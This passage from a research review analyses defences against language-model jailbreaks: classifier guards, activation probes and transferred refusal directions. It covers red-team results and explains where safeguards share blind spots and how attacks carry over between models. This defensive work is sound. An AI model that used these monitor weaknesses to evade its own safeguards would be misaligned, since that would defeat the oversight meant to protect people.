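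The most thoroughly tested example comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer as the model wrote it, so the system could stop an answer partway through. To train the classifiers, they wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution, and had language models generate examples of each. They then varied the examples with translations, paraphrases and known types of jailbreak.

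The protected system refused more than 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype that refused far more readily. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none of them found a technique that got the prototype to answer all ten target questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would.

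In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then found weaknesses in this design and replaced its two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. This difference could be due to chance, because at the old rate we would expect about four in 226,000 queries, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. A version that uses less computation, by sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, had five in 569,000, which makes a real improvement more likely.

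The final version, which added a probe on the guarded model's own activations, flagged only 0.05% of real traffic and used about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a technique that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. Experts outside the main testing programme had done so against the version without probes, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

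A classifier built from a similar model may share that model's blind spots. Anthropic fine-tuned several of these classifiers from small Claude models to protect larger ones. This is a concern because Goel and colleagues found, after adjusting for accuracy, that all nine models they used as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% compared with 41%).

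A classifier built from a model may not share that model's weaknesses, because it has a different task and different training data. Goel and colleagues' judges had no special training and had to know the right answer themselves, so they accepted mistakes they would have made. Anthropic's classifiers learned from labelled examples of harm, including disguised ones. Earlier experiments also suggest that a model can recognise harm and still answer. A classifier built from such a model could use that recognition without inheriting the weak connection between recognising harm and refusing.

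The published results support the reply, at least for a narrow range of topics. The share of jailbreak attempts that the system did not refuse fell from 86% to under 5%, even though the classifier and chat model came from the same company. Karne's monitors mostly came from companies other than Gemma's developer and still missed much of what Gemma answered. But neither study separates the effects of the base model and the training data. Researchers could do this by training classifiers from two base models on each of two datasets, then testing whether changing the base model or the data does more to reduce the failures the classifiers share with the chat model. Chemical and biological weapons are easier to define than harm in general, so the same approach may work less well for other topics.

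The two studies also seem to disagree about probes. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes picked up signals external classifiers missed, but in Karne's tests probes added almost nothing. This may be because Cunningham's probes monitor the answer as the model writes it, while Karne's check only the request. An attacker chooses every word of the request but controls the answer only indirectly, so a check on the request and a check on the answer may fail more independently than two checks on the request.

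### Carrying a defence from one model to another

Similar representations can help defenders too. If two models represent harm in similar ways, a developer may be able to reuse one model's detector on the other instead of building a new one. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* matches refusal directions by rotation, and also tests detector reuse when the target model has very few labelled examples.

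The researchers compared two ways of using the same 4 to 64 labelled prompts to get a harm direction in Falcon-Mamba. One computed the direction directly from the prompts, and the other used them to fit a map that carried over a harm direction from Llama. They tested both on a kind of harm that the labelled prompts did not cover. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the detector using the direction from Llama caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and the one using the directly computed direction caught 62.8%, so the Llama-based detector missed almost a third fewer.

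Both detectors had the same number of labels from the target model, but the transported direction also drew on plentiful labels from Llama. This advantage is reasonable, since a developer with a new model would often have an older, well-studied one to borrow from. The gain disappeared when the test prompts resembled the training prompts, because both detectors were already nearly perfect. The transported direction is therefore useful for recognising unfamiliar kinds of harm when labels from the target model are scarce.

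Reusing a detector also makes defences more alike. If many companies transferred the same harm direction to their models, an attack that hid a request from one detector would be more likely to hide it from the others. A transferred detector is a sensible way to protect a new model quickly, but a poor choice as an independent second check on the model it came from.

### Which differences should matter

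If attacks transfer because models have similar representations, combining models from different providers or with different architectures adds little protection by itself. Llama and Falcon-Mamba differ in both, yet a rotation could match their refusal directions. Goel and colleagues found that alternative architectures such as Mamba may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse. Using a model trained for a different task should help more, because training a classifier to judge finished answers should favour features that a chat model ignores when deciding whether to reply. New training data should help when it changes which features the classifier relies on, as it did for Qwen3Guard.

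If two models need only behave alike for an attack to transfer between them, their internal differences don't protect a defence that combines them. Developers would then vary refusal training first, since it most directly determines what a model does with a disguised request. They would have to choose pairs of models by running the same attacks on both and counting how many succeed against both, because a pair with almost identical activations could turn out to be a better choice than a pair with very different ones.

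If shared weaknesses come from common data and lineage, the main concern in choosing models is their ancestry. The near-perfect agreement between models from one pre-training run suggests that two fine-tuned versions of one base model would be the worst choice. Using two providers would help only if they had not taken their refusal examples from the same public datasets or the same older chatbot. Separate pre-training data may matter less than separate refusal data, but there is little evidence for this. When the safety data was replaced in one experiment on the small models, sharing a pre-training run raised the correlation by about as much as before (0.178, compared with 0.175). The models compared had the same safety data, so the result leaves open whether models with different safety data would fail on different attacks.

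Of the five differences, only a difference in task should help under all three explanations, because it usually brings different outputs and different training examples. It doesn't guarantee protection, since Karne's text classifiers had a different task from Gemma and still shared its blind spot. Where one check is much stronger than the rest, as the guard model was around Vicuna, improving that check will probably stop more attacks than adding another that merely works differently.
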